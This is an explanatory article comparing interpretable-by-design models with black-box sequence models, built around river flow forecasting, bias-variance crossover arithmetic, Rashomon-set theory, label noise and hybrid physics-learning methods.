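# Interpretable-by-design models versus black-box sequence models: when the accuracy trade-off matters

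## What are the two kinds of model, and what is the dispute about?

A predictive model is a procedure that turns inputs into an estimate of something not yet known. Training sets the model's adjustable numbers, called parameters, so that its outputs fit past data. In an interpretable-by-design model, the builder restricts the form before training so that a person can follow how the model gets from input to output. A black-box model can take almost any form and is usually too complicated for anyone to follow. The dispute is over whether the restriction reduces accuracy and, where it does, how much the loss matters.

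Much of the dispute concerns sequence models, which predict the next item in a series from the earlier ones. The items can be words, earthquakes, a person's choices or daily readings from a river gauge.

### One river, three models

To predict how high the river will be at the gauge tomorrow, hydrologists usually predict the flow (the volume of water that passes per unit of time) and work out the level from that.

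One way to predict a river's daily flow is to use a formula with a few named parameters. *Daily hydrological model GR4J*, a page from INRAE, the French national institute for agricultural and environmental research, describes one with four. Suppose 12 mm of rain is forecast for a day when air and plants could take up 2 mm. The formula subtracts the 2 mm, leaving 10 mm. Part of that, say 6 mm, enters a store that roughly represents the soil. The amount depends on how full the store already is and on its maximum capacity, X1. The remaining 4 mm, plus whatever percolates out of the store (say 1 mm), flows toward the river. Of those 5 mm, 90% passes through a delay and then a second store, and 10% through a delay alone. X4 sets the length of the delays in days, X3 the capacity of the second store, and X2 the water gained or lost underground. The two streams added together give the day's flow.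 A hydrologist can ask whether the local soil could plausibly hold as much water as the fitted value of X1 implies.

A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, has no built-in representation of soil or water stores. Kratzert, Herrnegger and colleagues (2019), in *NeuralHydrology*, gave a small LSTM five weather measurements for each of the previous 365 days. The network processes the days in order and updates a set of memory cells. For each day, learned "gates" control how much of the old memory to keep, how much new information to add and how much to pass on. After the last day, a final layer converts the result into a predicted flow. The memory cells may come to behave like stores of snow or groundwater, but the design doesn't require this.

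A transformer replaces the day-by-day memory with direct comparisons between items in the sequence. *Probing the limit of hydrologic predictability with the Transformer network* (Liu, Bian and Shen, 2023) describes the mechanism, which engineers first built for language. Each item gets three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The network compares one item's query with the other items' keys and mixes in more of the values whose keys match best. A January snowfall can therefore affect an April prediction directly, whereas an LSTM has to carry that information through every day in between.

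Both networks are flexible, but they have different inductive biases, meaning that their designs favor different answers when the data allow several. Liu and colleagues suggest that a running memory suits rivers because today's soil moisture matters far more for tomorrow's flow than last month's does. A more recent comparison weakly supports this. *Evaluating Transformer and LSTM Frameworks for Prediction in Ungauged Basins* (Akinrele, Halgren and colleagues, 2026) tested both designs on estimating upstream flow one hour ahead. With downstream readings included, the LSTM scored 0.93 and the transformer 0.90, where 1 is perfect; without them, both scored 0.56. The target flows came from a simulation, and the team did not search for each design's best settings.

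An LSTM is more opaque than GR4J mainly because no single number in it has a name and a unit, as GR4J's X1 does. Size matters less. *Fine Flood Forecasts* (2025) describes an LSTM with about 260,000 parameters, against GR4J's four, but that one network covers 6,375 river basins, which comes to about 41 parameters per basin.

### Kinds of restriction

Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, define an interpretable model as one that obeys constraints, specific to its field, that make its reasoning easier for people to understand. They write the training problem as

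$$\min_{f}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{Loss}(f,z_i)\;+\;C\cdot\text{Penalty}(f)$$

where *f* is the model, the first term is its average error on the *n* training examples *z*, and the penalty grows as the model gets harder to read. Some constraints are absolute and sit outside the sum. The constant *C* sets the exchange rate. If the penalty counts the rules in a rule list, the loss is the share of cases misclassified and *C* is 0.01, then training adds a rule only when it cuts the error by at least one percentage point.

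The penalty and the constraints can take several forms. Sparsity limits how many inputs or terms the model may use. Additivity makes the output a sum of separate contributions, so each input's effect can be drawn as its own curve. Monotonicity fixes the direction of an input's effect, so a river model could be barred from predicting less flow because more rain fell. A conservation rule prevents the model from creating or losing a quantity such as water. In Xia (2026), *From hydrological laws to catchment models*, any water that leaves one internal store for another must arrive there in full. The strongest restriction is an assumed mechanism, as in GR4J, where the builder writes down the process and the data only fill in its constants.

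The line between the two kinds of model is not sharp. Sankaran (2024), in *Data Science Principles for Interpretable and Explainable AI*, uses the test of simulatability, or whether a person could work out the prediction by hand from a description of the model. A short decision tree (a sequence of yes-or-no questions) passes. A deep tree or a linear formula with hundreds of terms is the same type of model as its shorter version, but is much harder to read. A neural network with one monotonicity rule is restricted but still mostly opaque. Xia's river model has fourteen internal states and 35 parameters per catchment, too many for anyone to work through in their head, but a hydrologist can name each part and test it separately. The right restriction also depends on the data. Rudin and colleagues point out that a photograph classifier that used only a few pixels would be sparse, but hardly anyone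 would find it easier to understand.

### Black boxes and explanations

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, distinguishes two kinds of black box, models that are too complicated for any person to comprehend and models that are trade secrets. COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, is a black box only because it is secret. Rudin judges from its documentation that people could understand it if its owner published it. A large neural network is still too complicated to comprehend after its weights are published. Below, "black box" means a model that is too complicated to comprehend, unless otherwise stated.

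In a readable model, the steps a person follows are the steps that produce the output. For a black box, people use a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training. Kratzert and colleagues applied integrated gradients, a technique that estimates how much each input contributed to an output, to their LSTM to find how many days of past weather influenced a given prediction. For a snowy basin, they found under 10 to 20 days in summer and 140 to 150 days by about April, roughly the length of the winter's snow build-up. This fits what hydrologists know, but it doesn't show how the network combined those days, and a post-hoc explanation can be wrong about the model it describes. How closely an explanation matches what the model computes is usually called faithfulness, and Rudin objects to post-hoc explanations largely because they can lack it.

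### How to score a forecast

A flexible model can fit its training data very closely by memorising accidental patterns in it, so a fair comparison needs held-out data, which is not used in training. Kratzert and colleagues had about 33 years of records. They trained on the first 15, used the next few to choose among versions of the model, and kept roughly the last 13 for the final score. They needed separate years for the final score because picking the best of many versions also fits the model to the data used to pick it. Xia withheld years in the same way, which tests whether a model can predict later years for rivers in its training data. Xia also kept 10% of the catchments in Britain and the United States out of training altogether, which tests whether the model can make predictions for new rivers.

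Many models give probabilities instead of a single number, and the usual score for those is the log-likelihood. Take the probability that the model gave to what actually happened at each step, take its logarithm, and add up the results:

$$\log L=\sum_{t}\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Suppose the river floods. A model that assigned this a probability of 0.8 scores −0.22 for that day, one that assigned 0.5 scores −0.69, and one that assigned 0.01 scores −4.6. Higher is better, and confident mistakes lower the score sharply. For continuous quantities, probability density replaces probability and the total can rise above zero, so a score means little except in comparison with another model's score on the same data. A lead of 0.1 per day means the better model assigned about 10.5% more probability to the actual outcomes, as a geometric average.

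Held-out data usually resemble the training data, so testing on them can miss failures that appear under other conditions. Out-of-distribution testing scores a model under conditions that differ from those in training, such as a drought after decades of wet years. Rudin describes a neural network for reading X-rays, studied by Zech and colleagues, that had learned to use the word "portable" printed in the image. The word indicated the type of machine, not anything about the patient's anatomy. A model that relies on such a shortcut can do well on more images from the same hospitals, then fail when the equipment changes.

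### The dispute

The dispute is older than deep learning. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, divided statisticians into two cultures. By his estimate, 98% belonged to a data-modelling culture, which assumes a random mechanism behind the data, fits its parameters and draws conclusions from them. The other 2% treated the mechanism as unknown and looked for any function that predicted well on a test set. Breiman sided with the 2%. He objected that conclusions from an assumed model describe the model's mechanism, and hold for nature only if the model imitates nature well. Predictive accuracy is the obvious way to check this, but he found that his colleagues seldom reported it.

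He also thought that simplicity and accuracy conflict. He graded single decision trees A+ for interpretability and B for prediction. Random forests, which take a vote among many trees, got A+ for prediction and F for interpretability. He advised aiming for accuracy first and then trying to understand why the model works.

One of his examples shows what he had in mind, and also complicates it. The data covered 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability, misclassified 17.4% of held-out patients using all 19 variables. A random forest misclassified 12.3%, and it singled out two variables whose importance the regression had missed. Breiman then tried one of those two in a logistic regression by itself, and the error came to 15.7%, better than the full regression had managed. A formula with one variable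 is about as readable as a model gets. So part of the forest's value lay in pointing to a better simple model. (The whole gap between the forest and the full regression comes to about eight patients, so the percentages deserve some caution.)

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, calls it a myth that there is *necessarily* a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Her claim is strongest for structured data whose features are individually meaningful, such as age or number of past offences. She gives the example of a project to predict electrical grid failures in New York City, where the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the results let the team find and fix errors in the data, which improved accuracy more than any choice of algorithm did. Rudin and colleagues concede that neural networks currently have the advantage for images, sound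 and text, but argue that some forms of interpretability can be built into those networks without loss of accuracy. They also class time series as raw data, along with images. Sequences are therefore largely outside the kind of data for which the claim is best supported, and whether an interpretable model can match a black box on them has to be settled case by case.

Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that AI researchers keep building their own knowledge into systems, which helps in the short term, but that search and learning, general methods that exploit growing computing power, eventually outperform those systems. In chess, massive search beat the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same pattern appeared in Go some twenty years later, in speech recognition from the 1970s on, and in computer vision.

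Sutton argues against built-in knowledge, which is not quite the same as readability, so his argument applies directly to a river model with assumed stores but much less to a short rule list that an algorithm found in the data. In his best cases, more computing power can also produce more data, which isn't possible in many sciences. A Go program can generate games by playing itself for as long as the computer has time, but more computing power doesn't lengthen a river's records. This doesn't refute him, because records from thousands of rivers can be pooled, as the large LSTMs do, but it makes the outcome less predictable than in Go. In November 2026, Xia reported that a model built on assumed physical laws, with no neural network making the daily predictions, roughly matched single LSTMs.

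### Three uses of a model

People in this dispute talk past each other partly because some want models to forecast, some to decide about a particular case, and some to understand how the world works.

The case for a black box can be strong in forecasting. The statistician David Cox disagreed with the main argument of Breiman's paper, but in his reply he somewhat reluctantly accepted that a purely empirical approach is sometimes better, provided the situations to be predicted closely resemble those in the data. He gave real-time flood forecasting as a likely example. For predictions under quite different conditions, he thought that working without some understanding of the underlying process becomes increasingly tentative.

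Deciding about a case is different from forecasting it, because the decision can change the outcome. Sankaran describes work by Caruana and colleagues on pneumonia patients, meant to help a hospital choose whom to admit. Their model had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die. This was true because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively, so using the model to send them home would have put them in danger. The researchers could see the association and remove it, because the model was editable. A better accuracy score on the old records would not have exposed the problem, since the association was real in those records. Rudin and colleagues consider this protection unnecessary for low-stakes decisions such as advertising, and for cases where a person can check and correct the output afterwards.

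Prediction is seldom enough for understanding. Bradley Efron, another statistician who replied to Breiman, remarked that the post office is happy with any method that reads handwritten addresses correctly, while most statistical surveys ultimately aim to identify causes. But a readable model does not necessarily identify causes either. The asthma association was easy to see, but it reflected past hospital practice, not the disease. In *Causally Colored Reflections on Leo Breiman's "Statistical Modeling"* (2020), the computer scientist Judea Pearl, known for his work on causality, distinguishes models that describe data from models of the process that generates them. GR4J and a linear regression of river flow on rainfall are both readable, but GR4J also describes where the water goes between the rain and the gauge, and that description can be wrong even when the model's forecasts are good.

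## Why might a restricted model lose accuracy, and why might it lose none?

A few years of records are enough to fit GR4J's four parameters, but if its equations misrepresent the catchment, even a century of records won't correct them. An LSTM can fit almost any relation between weather and flow, but with too little data it also fits chance patterns in the records. Restricting the model therefore reduces accuracy when the error from wrong equations is larger than the error an unrestricted model makes from having too little data.

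### Splitting the error

Statisticians split a model's expected squared error on new data into parts:

$$\text{expected error}=\text{noise}+\text{approximation error}+\text{estimation error}$$

Noise is the part of the outcome that the inputs don't determine, such as the effect of a cloudburst that missed every rain gauge. No model with the same inputs can remove it. Approximation error is the error, beyond noise, that the best model of the chosen form would still make with unlimited data. It is zero only if that form can express the true relation between inputs and outcome. Estimation error arises because data are limited, so the fitted parameters miss their best values.

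Linear regression lets us put numbers on this. Suppose the outcome is a weighted sum of *P* inputs plus noise with variance *s*². A flexible model uses all *P* inputs and a restricted one uses only *p* of them. With *n* independent observations, ordinary least squares adds about *s*²/*n* of estimation error for each parameter it fits. The restricted model also has a squared bias *b*², the average squared gap between its best possible predictions and the true relation. Beyond the noise, which both models share, the errors are

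$$\text{restricted: } b^2+\frac{s^2p}{n}\qquad\qquad \text{flexible: } \frac{s^2P}{n}$$

and the restricted model wins as long as

$$n<\frac{s^2(P-p)}{b^2}.$$

With *s*² = 1, *p* = 10, *P* = 1,000 and *b*² = 0.01, the crossover comes at 990/0.01 = 99,000 observations.

| Observations | Restricted model's error beyond noise | Flexible model's error beyond noise |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0110 | 0.1000 |
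| 99,000 | 0.0101 | 0.0101 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0100 | 0.0010 |

Doubling the standard deviation of the noise, so that *s*² = 4, moves the crossover to 396,000. Halving the bias *b* has the same effect.

The restricted model can gain more accuracy below the crossover than it can lose above it. At 10,000 observations, the flexible model is worse by 0.089. With enough data it becomes better, but never by more than *b*², which is 0.01 here, or 1% of the noise variance. So a slightly wrong restriction can be sensible even for someone who expects plenty of data.

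The formula is exact when the new cases have the same inputs as the training cases. For fresh inputs from a bell-shaped distribution, the crossover in the first example is nearer 100,000, a difference that hardly matters. For sequences, dependence between observations matters more. If each day's flow has a correlation of 0.9 with the previous day's, and the correlation fades geometrically, 33 years of daily readings (about 12,000) estimate the average flow only as precisely as about 630 independent readings would. The formula also assumes that the flexible model has no bias. If it has a squared bias *B*², the denominator becomes *b*² − *B*², and the flexible model never catches up if *B*² is at least as large as *b*².

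### Why parameter counts mislead

Using the river LSTM's parameter count for *P* would greatly overestimate the crossover, because the rule of *s*²/*n* per parameter assumes that the fit leaves every parameter free to follow the data, which training a network seldom does. With about 260,000 parameters against GR4J's four, and the same *s*² and *b*² as before, the crossover would be 26 million observations, or some 71,000 years of daily readings from one river.

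Ridge regression, which penalizes large weights, shows why. Along each independent direction in the inputs, the penalty leaves a fraction *d*/(*d* + *k*) of a free parameter, where *d* measures how much the data vary in that direction and *k* is the penalty's strength. Suppose a model has 1,000 parameters and *k* = 1, with *d* = 99 in ten directions and *d* = 0.01 in the other 990. The ten directions count for 0.99 of a parameter each and the rest for about 0.01 each, so the model has about 20 effective parameters. If the penalty added no bias (it usually adds some), the crossover in the first example would fall from 99,000 to roughly 1,000.

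Parameters can also be redundant. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, give the example of a formula with one coefficient for age in years and another for age in days. The formula could express everything it does now with only one of them.

Large networks depart further from the simple rule. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2019) described a pattern they called double descent. As a model grows, its error on new data first falls, then rises as the parameter count approaches the number of training examples, and then often falls again. Once the parameter count passes that number, many parameter settings fit the training data perfectly, and common training methods tend to find ones that give comparatively smooth functions. The error still splits into the same parts, but the effective number of parameters depends on the data and the training method, so nobody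 can determine it from the network's design alone.

### More data never corrects a wrong form

Part of the formula matches Sutton's argument that general methods eventually overtake built-in knowledge. As *n* grows, *s*²*P*/*n* shrinks toward zero while *b*² stays constant. With ten million observations in the example, the flexible model's excess error is 0.0001 and the restricted model's is still 0.01. With enough data, a model with a fixed restriction that is even slightly wrong will be less accurate than a flexible model that can represent the true relationship.

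The timing of the crossover and the accuracy gained after it both depend on *b*². If the restriction is correct, *b*² is zero and there is no crossover. For example, a rule that water can't vanish inside a catchment helps most when data are scarce, and it doesn't reduce accuracy even when they are plentiful. If *b*² is tiny, the crossover may lie beyond any dataset that people will ever collect, and the gain in accuracy after it would be tiny too. Researchers can also revise the restriction. A hydrologist who notices that a model's errors cluster in spring can add a snow store, which adds a parameter or two but may lower *b*². The history of chess and speech recognition gives some reason to doubt that such repairs can continue indefinitely, but they may be enough in a field with short records.

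Restricted models have both won and lost in general time-series forecasting, which covers anything from electricity use to road traffic. *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2022) compared the specialised transformers of the time with simple linear models that predict each future value as a weighted sum of past values. The linear models won across nine standard datasets, often by a wide margin. Estimation error from a shortage of data was probably not the whole problem, because in one of the paper's own checks, two of the transformers mostly did better on the traffic data after training on a shorter stretch of it. Design also mattered. Within months, *A Time Series is Worth 64 Words* (Nie and colleagues) beat the linear models on most of the same datasets with a transformer that took in blocks of consecutive values instead of one time step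 at a time.

Pretraining then changed *n*. Amazon's Chronos (2024) trained on a large collection of series from many fields, together with synthetic ones, and could forecast a new series without any further training. In 2025 TiRex, a recurrent network of 35 million parameters descended from the LSTM, took the lead on GIFT-Eval, a benchmark of 23 datasets, ahead of several larger transformers. Amazon's Chronos-2 passed it that October. So the linear models' win in 2022 is good evidence about networks trained from scratch on one dataset, and weak evidence about networks that have already learned from thousands of other series. (Pretraining also makes fair testing harder, since a series counts as held-out data only if nothing in the training collection gives it away.)

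### Many good models

To use the crossover formula, one needs *b*², which nobody knows in advance. Rudin and her co-authors at Duke have asked whether one can tell that a simple, accurate model exists before searching for it. They start from what Breiman called the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crime. Many different models often fit a dataset about equally well. For a class of models *F* and a margin θ, Semenova, Rudin and Parr define the Rashomon set as

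$$\hat R(F,\theta)=\{f\in F:\ \hat L(f)\le \hat L(\hat f)+\theta\}$$

where *L̂*(*f*) is a model's average error on the training data and *f̂* is the model in the class with the lowest such error. If the error is the share of cases misclassified and θ = 0.01, the set holds every model within one percentage point of the best. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the whole class that falls in the set.

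The paper's main argument that accurate simple models exist is geometric. It considers a complex class of models, such as linear formulas with any coefficients, and a simpler class inside it, such as scoring systems with a few whole-number coefficients. Suppose every good complex model has a simple model within some distance δ. If the Rashomon set has room for *B* separate balls of radius δ, each ball contains a simple model, so at least *B* simple models are about as accurate as the best complex one. The theorem requires a smooth loss, meaning that a small change in a model changes its error only slightly, and a simple class that is spread throughout the complex one. The paper acknowledges that most of these conditions are hard to check for real methods and datasets.

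A second version of the argument relies on random sampling. If 1% of 100,000 complex models are good, then 526 models picked at random have a more than 99% chance of including a good one. They call this setup artificial, and real Rashomon sets are far smaller than 1% of the class. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) repeats the group's earlier estimate that even large Rashomon sets make up only about 10⁻³⁷ percent of the class. At that rate, a random sample would need more than 10³⁹ simple models to be likely to contain a good one. The case therefore rests on the geometric condition that simple models lie close to good complex ones. A "large" ratio here means large compared with other datasets or classes.

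In their experiments, Semenova, Rudin and Parr found that when the Rashomon set was large, most standard algorithms performed about equally well and accurate simple models existed. Practitioners can therefore compare several quite different methods before searching for a readable model. If the methods reach the same held-out accuracy, that is some indirect evidence that the search is more likely to succeed.

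### What noise does

Why would so many models be equally good? Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, point to randomness in the outcome, such as whether a released prisoner happens to find a job. Suppose chance flips each label with probability ρ. A model that errs on a share *L* of clean cases then errs on

$$L_\rho=\rho+(1-2\rho)L$$

of the noisy ones. With ρ = 0.2, an error rate of 10% becomes 26% and one of 15% becomes 29%. The gap between the two models has shrunk from five points to three, and it takes nearly three times as many test cases to tell them apart.

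The paper also explains how noisy labels can lead to simpler models. Label noise raises the variance of the loss, which loosens a bound on how far performance on new data can fall short of performance in training. Analysts who check their models on held-out data notice the shortfall and switch to a simpler class. In simulations on four datasets, the validation procedure chose shallower decision trees as the team flipped more labels. A larger share of the models in the simpler class is good, because the number of bad models grows faster than the number of good ones as a class gets larger. The team proved this last step for complete decision trees under certain conditions, including that the data contain enough useless features, and observed it on 19 datasets. According to the geometric argument, a larger share of good models makes even simpler ones more likely.

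The effect doesn't depend entirely on the analyst's reaction. In another experiment, the team kept the model class fixed at sparse trees of depth four and flipped up to a quarter of the labels in 12 datasets. On average, the number of trees in the Rashomon set rose with the noise.

A year later Boner, Chen and colleagues, in *Using Noise to Infer Aspects of Simplicity Without Learning*, worked out how much simplification to expect. As before, training minimises error plus a penalty, written here as λ times complexity *R*(*f*). Put the noisy error into that objective, drop the constant ρ and divide by 1 − 2ρ:

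$$\min_f\; L_\rho(f)+\lambda R(f)\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \min_f\; L(f)+\frac{\lambda}{1-2\rho}R(f)$$

Label noise acts like a heavier penalty on complexity. Suppose an extra leaf in a decision tree has to cut the measured error by one percentage point to be worth adding. If a quarter of the labels are flipped, the leaf has to cut the error on clean labels by two points.

The derivation also shows that when λ is zero, the best model is the same with or without noise, because random flips shrink every gap by the same factor and never reverse a ranking. A complex model that is truly better stays better, and enough data will reveal it. Noise delays the crossover and shrinks the complex model's gain after it.

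### Where the theorems stop

The theorems are narrower than the claim that "noisy data favour simple models". They assume that each case is an independent draw from one fixed distribution. Earthquakes in a catalogue are not independent, since one can trigger the next, and none of the results covers changing conditions. Most of the noise results concern two-class labels and count misclassifications, a measure that jumps from 0 to 1. The geometric theorem needs a smooth loss, which leaves a gap between the two parts of the argument. Semenova, Chen and colleagues say that experiments, more than tight bounds, support the link between noise and larger Rashomon sets.

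Noise alone is also not enough to make a restricted model competitive. Suppose there are 20 yes-or-no features, with every combination equally likely, and the label depends on whether the number of yeses is odd. A decision tree that leaves out even one feature does no better than a coin toss, and a complete tree needs 2²⁰ leaves, about a million. If 20% of the labels are flipped, the correct rule errs 20% of the time, but every small tree still errs 50% of the time because none comes close to the true function. Yet the correct rule, "count the yeses and check whether the total is odd", is easy to read. Small trees were the wrong restriction for this problem, and someone who had tried only trees might have concluded that it needed a black box.

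Rudin (2025) argues in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that the conflict Breiman saw between simplicity and accuracy disappears when there is enough noise and the simple class approximates the complex one well. She thinks he saw a conflict partly because the simple models of his day were linear formulas and trees grown one split at a time, without a search for the best tree overall. A formula that adds up a separate curve for each input can let the predicted risk of reoffending fall with age and then level off, which a linear formula can't. In the terms used above, better simple classes have a smaller *b*².

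Rudin's account of the exceptions is less convincing for sequences. She classes vision and language as "non-noisy" problems, where the input determines the label, and says this is why very complex networks dominate them. This fits image recognition, since a photograph of a chair always shows a chair. But a language model's basic task is to predict the next word, and most sentences can continue in many ways. Complex networks therefore dominate a task that is noisy by her definition. The second condition seems to fail instead, because no known class of readable models closely approximates the relation between a long text and its next word.

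Parikh (2026), in *Why are there many equally good models?*, separates statistical causes of the Rashomon effect, such as limited samples and noise, from structural ones, such as variables that nobody recorded. A larger sample can break ties that have statistical causes, but it can't decide between two explanations that differ only in a variable missing from every row.

The group's most recent work replaces some of this inference with direct search. PRAXIS, an algorithm that Heile and colleagues presented in June 2026, approximates the complete set of near-optimal sparse decision trees. The search is hard because even 20 features allow about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ trees of depth four. PRAXIS quickly estimates how low the error could be after each possible split, and drops the split if that estimate exceeds the error budget. Earlier methods could need exponential time for each tree they returned, whereas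 the time per tree for PRAXIS is polynomial in the number of features and the depth. In tests it regularly recovered almost the whole set. A user can then search the set for a tree that avoids a suspect feature or treats two groups more equally.

PRAXIS measures each tree against the best tree it finds, so it can't show on its own whether trees are accurate enough. That requires comparing the best tree with a black box on held-out data. For eight datasets on reoffending and credit default, Boner and colleagues report that trees with four to ten leaves reach black-box accuracy. In an interview that Scallan (2026) published in August, Rudin described the results as showing "under very general conditions" that simple models match complex ones when data are noisy. That seems a fair summary for tables of loan applicants or patients, but it goes beyond what the theorems prove for sequences.

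### Is the trade-off an artefact of design?

Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, make the bolder claim that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is "an artefact of model design". They offer a general recipe for building models around concepts that people understand, such as "round" or "small" for a model that recognises apples. The model must use each concept as its user does, base its prediction on the concepts alone, and combine them in a way simple enough for the user to follow, such as a weighted sum.

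Their own mathematics shows that these requirements can cost accuracy. Write *Z* for the full input, *C* for the concepts computed from it, *Ŷ* for the prediction and *Y* for the true outcome, and let *I* measure how much one quantity reveals about another. Then

$$I(Y;\hat Y)\le I(Y;C)\le I(Y;Z).$$

Each step can lose information but can't add any. If texture helps to identify apples but isn't among the concepts, the model can't use it. This is again approximation error, which more data won't reduce.

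To fix this, the team adds a residual, an unrestricted network that supplies whatever the concepts miss. In a simple version, the final output is the sum of the readable part and the residual. Training fits the readable part on its own and fits the residual only to what is left over, so the residual can't learn what the concepts could predict. Changing a concept should also shift the full model's output exactly as it shifts the readable part's, which the team encourages in training but doesn't guarantee. If setting "round" to zero lowers the apple score by 0.5 in the readable part, it should do the same in the full model.

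The experiments used small language models with the architecture of OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019), trained on simple children's stories with 623 concepts and a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token, where lower is better. The model that used concepts alone had more than ten times the perplexity of a black-box model of similar size. This is a deficit of more than 2.3 in log-likelihood per token, which is very large by the standards of most model comparisons. Adding the residual closed most of the gap. The abstract says that the new models "match" opaque ones, but the results section reports only that the gap became much smaller.

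Even an exact match wouldn't show that the trade-off had disappeared. Two inputs with identical concepts can get different predictions when the residual is on, which violates the second requirement. Switching the residual off returns perplexity to about the level of the concepts-only model. The readable part therefore still has the full loss of accuracy from its restriction, and the residual, which is a black box, makes up for that loss.

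The design does let users steer the output through the concepts, even though they can't explain all of it. Changing a concept moved the next-token predictions about twice as much as in a model with an unconstrained residual, and by the same amount whether the residual was on or off. Adding a neural network to GR4J to correct its errors would be a similar compromise. A hydrologist could still read the stores, and the size of the network's corrections would show how much of the river's behaviour the formula leaves out.

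## How is scientific knowledge built into a model that learns from data?

Training a neural network to correct GR4J's errors is one of several ways to combine theory with learning. These methods differ in how much of the model the builder specifies before training, which depends partly on how much is known about the problem. In *Decoding complexity through machine learning is redefining scientific discovery*, Vinuesa, Cinnella and colleagues (2026) sort scientific problems by whether researchers know all, some or few of the governing equations, and argue that each situation needs different methods.

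| Method | What the builder fixes | What the data determine |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted equations | Every equation | A few constants |
| Neural network inside the equations | Most of the equations | Their parameters, or one missing term |
| Constrained architecture | A conservation law or a symmetry | Everything else |
| Penalty for breaking an equation | An equation the model may still violate | A network that roughly satisfies it |
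| Theory-derived inputs | How to calculate some of the inputs | The whole relation between inputs and output |

The table is ordered roughly from the tightest restriction to the loosest. The order is not exact because a heavy penalty for breaking a complete equation can restrict a network more than a single conservation law does.

### A store that drains

One small equation is enough to compare most of these methods. A store, such as the soil of a hillside, holds *S* millimetres of water. It gains rain at rate *P* and drains to the river at rate *S*/*k*, so a fuller store drains faster:

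$$\frac{dS}{dt}=P-\frac{S}{k}$$

The constant *k* is measured in days. With *k* = 5, each day's outflow is a fifth of the water stored at the start of that day. You can calculate the next day's storage by hand by subtracting this outflow and adding the day's rain.

| Day | Storage at start (mm) | Rain (mm) | Outflow (mm) | Storage at end (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.00 | 0 | 10.00 | 40.00 |
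| 2 | 40.00 | 20 | 8.00 | 52.00 |
| 3 | 52.00 | 0 | 10.40 | 41.60 |
| 4 | 41.60 | 0 | 8.32 | 33.28 |

Over the four days, 20 mm of water came in and 36.72 mm flowed out, so the store fell by 16.72 mm. Daily steps only approximate the continuous equation (they leave 80% of the water after a dry day instead of 81.9%), but they still conserve water.

### Fitted equations

If the builder accepts the equation, they only have to find *k*. Between days 3 and 4, with no rain, the outflow fell by one fifth, from 10.40 to 8.32 mm, so *k* = 5. Real measurements are noisy, so a computer tries many values of *k* and keeps the one whose simulated flows come closest to the record. Hydrologists fit GR4J's four parameters in much the same way.

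This fails when the equation has the wrong form. Suppose the hillside actually drains at *S*²/250. At 50 mm of storage the outflow is 10 mm a day, as before, but at 25 mm it is 2.5 mm a day, while the formula with *k* = 5 predicts 5. The formula needs *k* = 5 to match the wet days and *k* = 10 to match the dry ones. No single value fits both, so the model will overestimate the river's flow in a drought or underestimate it in a flood.

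### A neural network inside the equations

A looser method keeps the parts of the equation that scientists trust and lets a network learn the rest. Shen, Appling and colleagues (2023), in *Differentiable modeling to unify machine learning and physical models and advance Geosciences*, describe three places for the network. It can supply a parameter, replace one module, or stand in for an unknown part of a governing equation. For the store, these might be

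$$\frac{dS}{dt}=P-\frac{S}{\text{NN}(\text{soil, slope})}$$

$$\frac{dS}{dt}=P-\text{NN}(S)$$

$$\frac{dS}{dt}=P-\frac{S}{k}+\text{NN}(S,\text{temperature})$$

where NN is the network. The first version lets a single network estimate *k* for thousands of catchments. The second learns the drainage rule, and the third could learn evaporation, which the original equation leaves out. The river model in *Distinct hydrologic response patterns and trends worldwide revealed by physics-embedded learning* (2025) takes the first route. An LSTM reads a catchment's weather and physical attributes and outputs the parameters of HBV, an established model built from water stores. Seismologists have built hybrid earthquake models along similar lines.

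Nobody has measured *k* or the drainage rule directly, so the network has to learn from errors in the final flow, which is called "end-to-end" training. With *a* defined as 1/*k* and a current guess of *a* = 0.25, the model predicts a day 2 flow of 50 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 9.375 mm, but the measured flow is 8 mm. Raising *a* would release a larger share of the water in the store on day 2 (an effect of +37.5 mm per unit of *a*), but the store would hold less because more had drained on day 1 (−12.5). The net effect is +25, so lowering *a* by 0.01 cuts the predicted flow by about 0.25 mm. If a network supplied *a*, the chain rule would extend this calculation to the network's weights.

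Software now does this automatically for every day and every weight, which is why Shen and colleagues call such models differentiable. An alternative is to change each weight slightly in turn and rerun the model, but that takes 10,001 runs for 10,000 weights. Older search methods could hardly handle more than a few dozen parameters.

In *Universal Differential Equations for Scientific Machine Learning*, Rackauckas, Ma and colleagues (2020) call any differential equation with a learned part a universal differential equation. *Assessment of Uncertainty Quantification in Universal Differential Equations* (2024) distinguishes designs in which the network provides a time-varying input to otherwise fixed equations from those in which it adds a term to the equations. Engineers use the second design to correct models of machines. In *Scientific Machine Learning-assisted Model Discovery from Telemetry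 Data* (2026), for example, a network adds a correction to a physics model's rates of change so that the simulation matches the sensor readings.

The learned part can be easy to read if it has only one input. A hydrologist can plot NN(*S*) against *S*, see the curve steepen, and perhaps recognise *S*²/250. The fixed equations also track quantities the model wasn't trained on, such as soil moisture. Unlike a plain network trained on flow, the model can therefore show that a flood occurred because the soil was already saturated.

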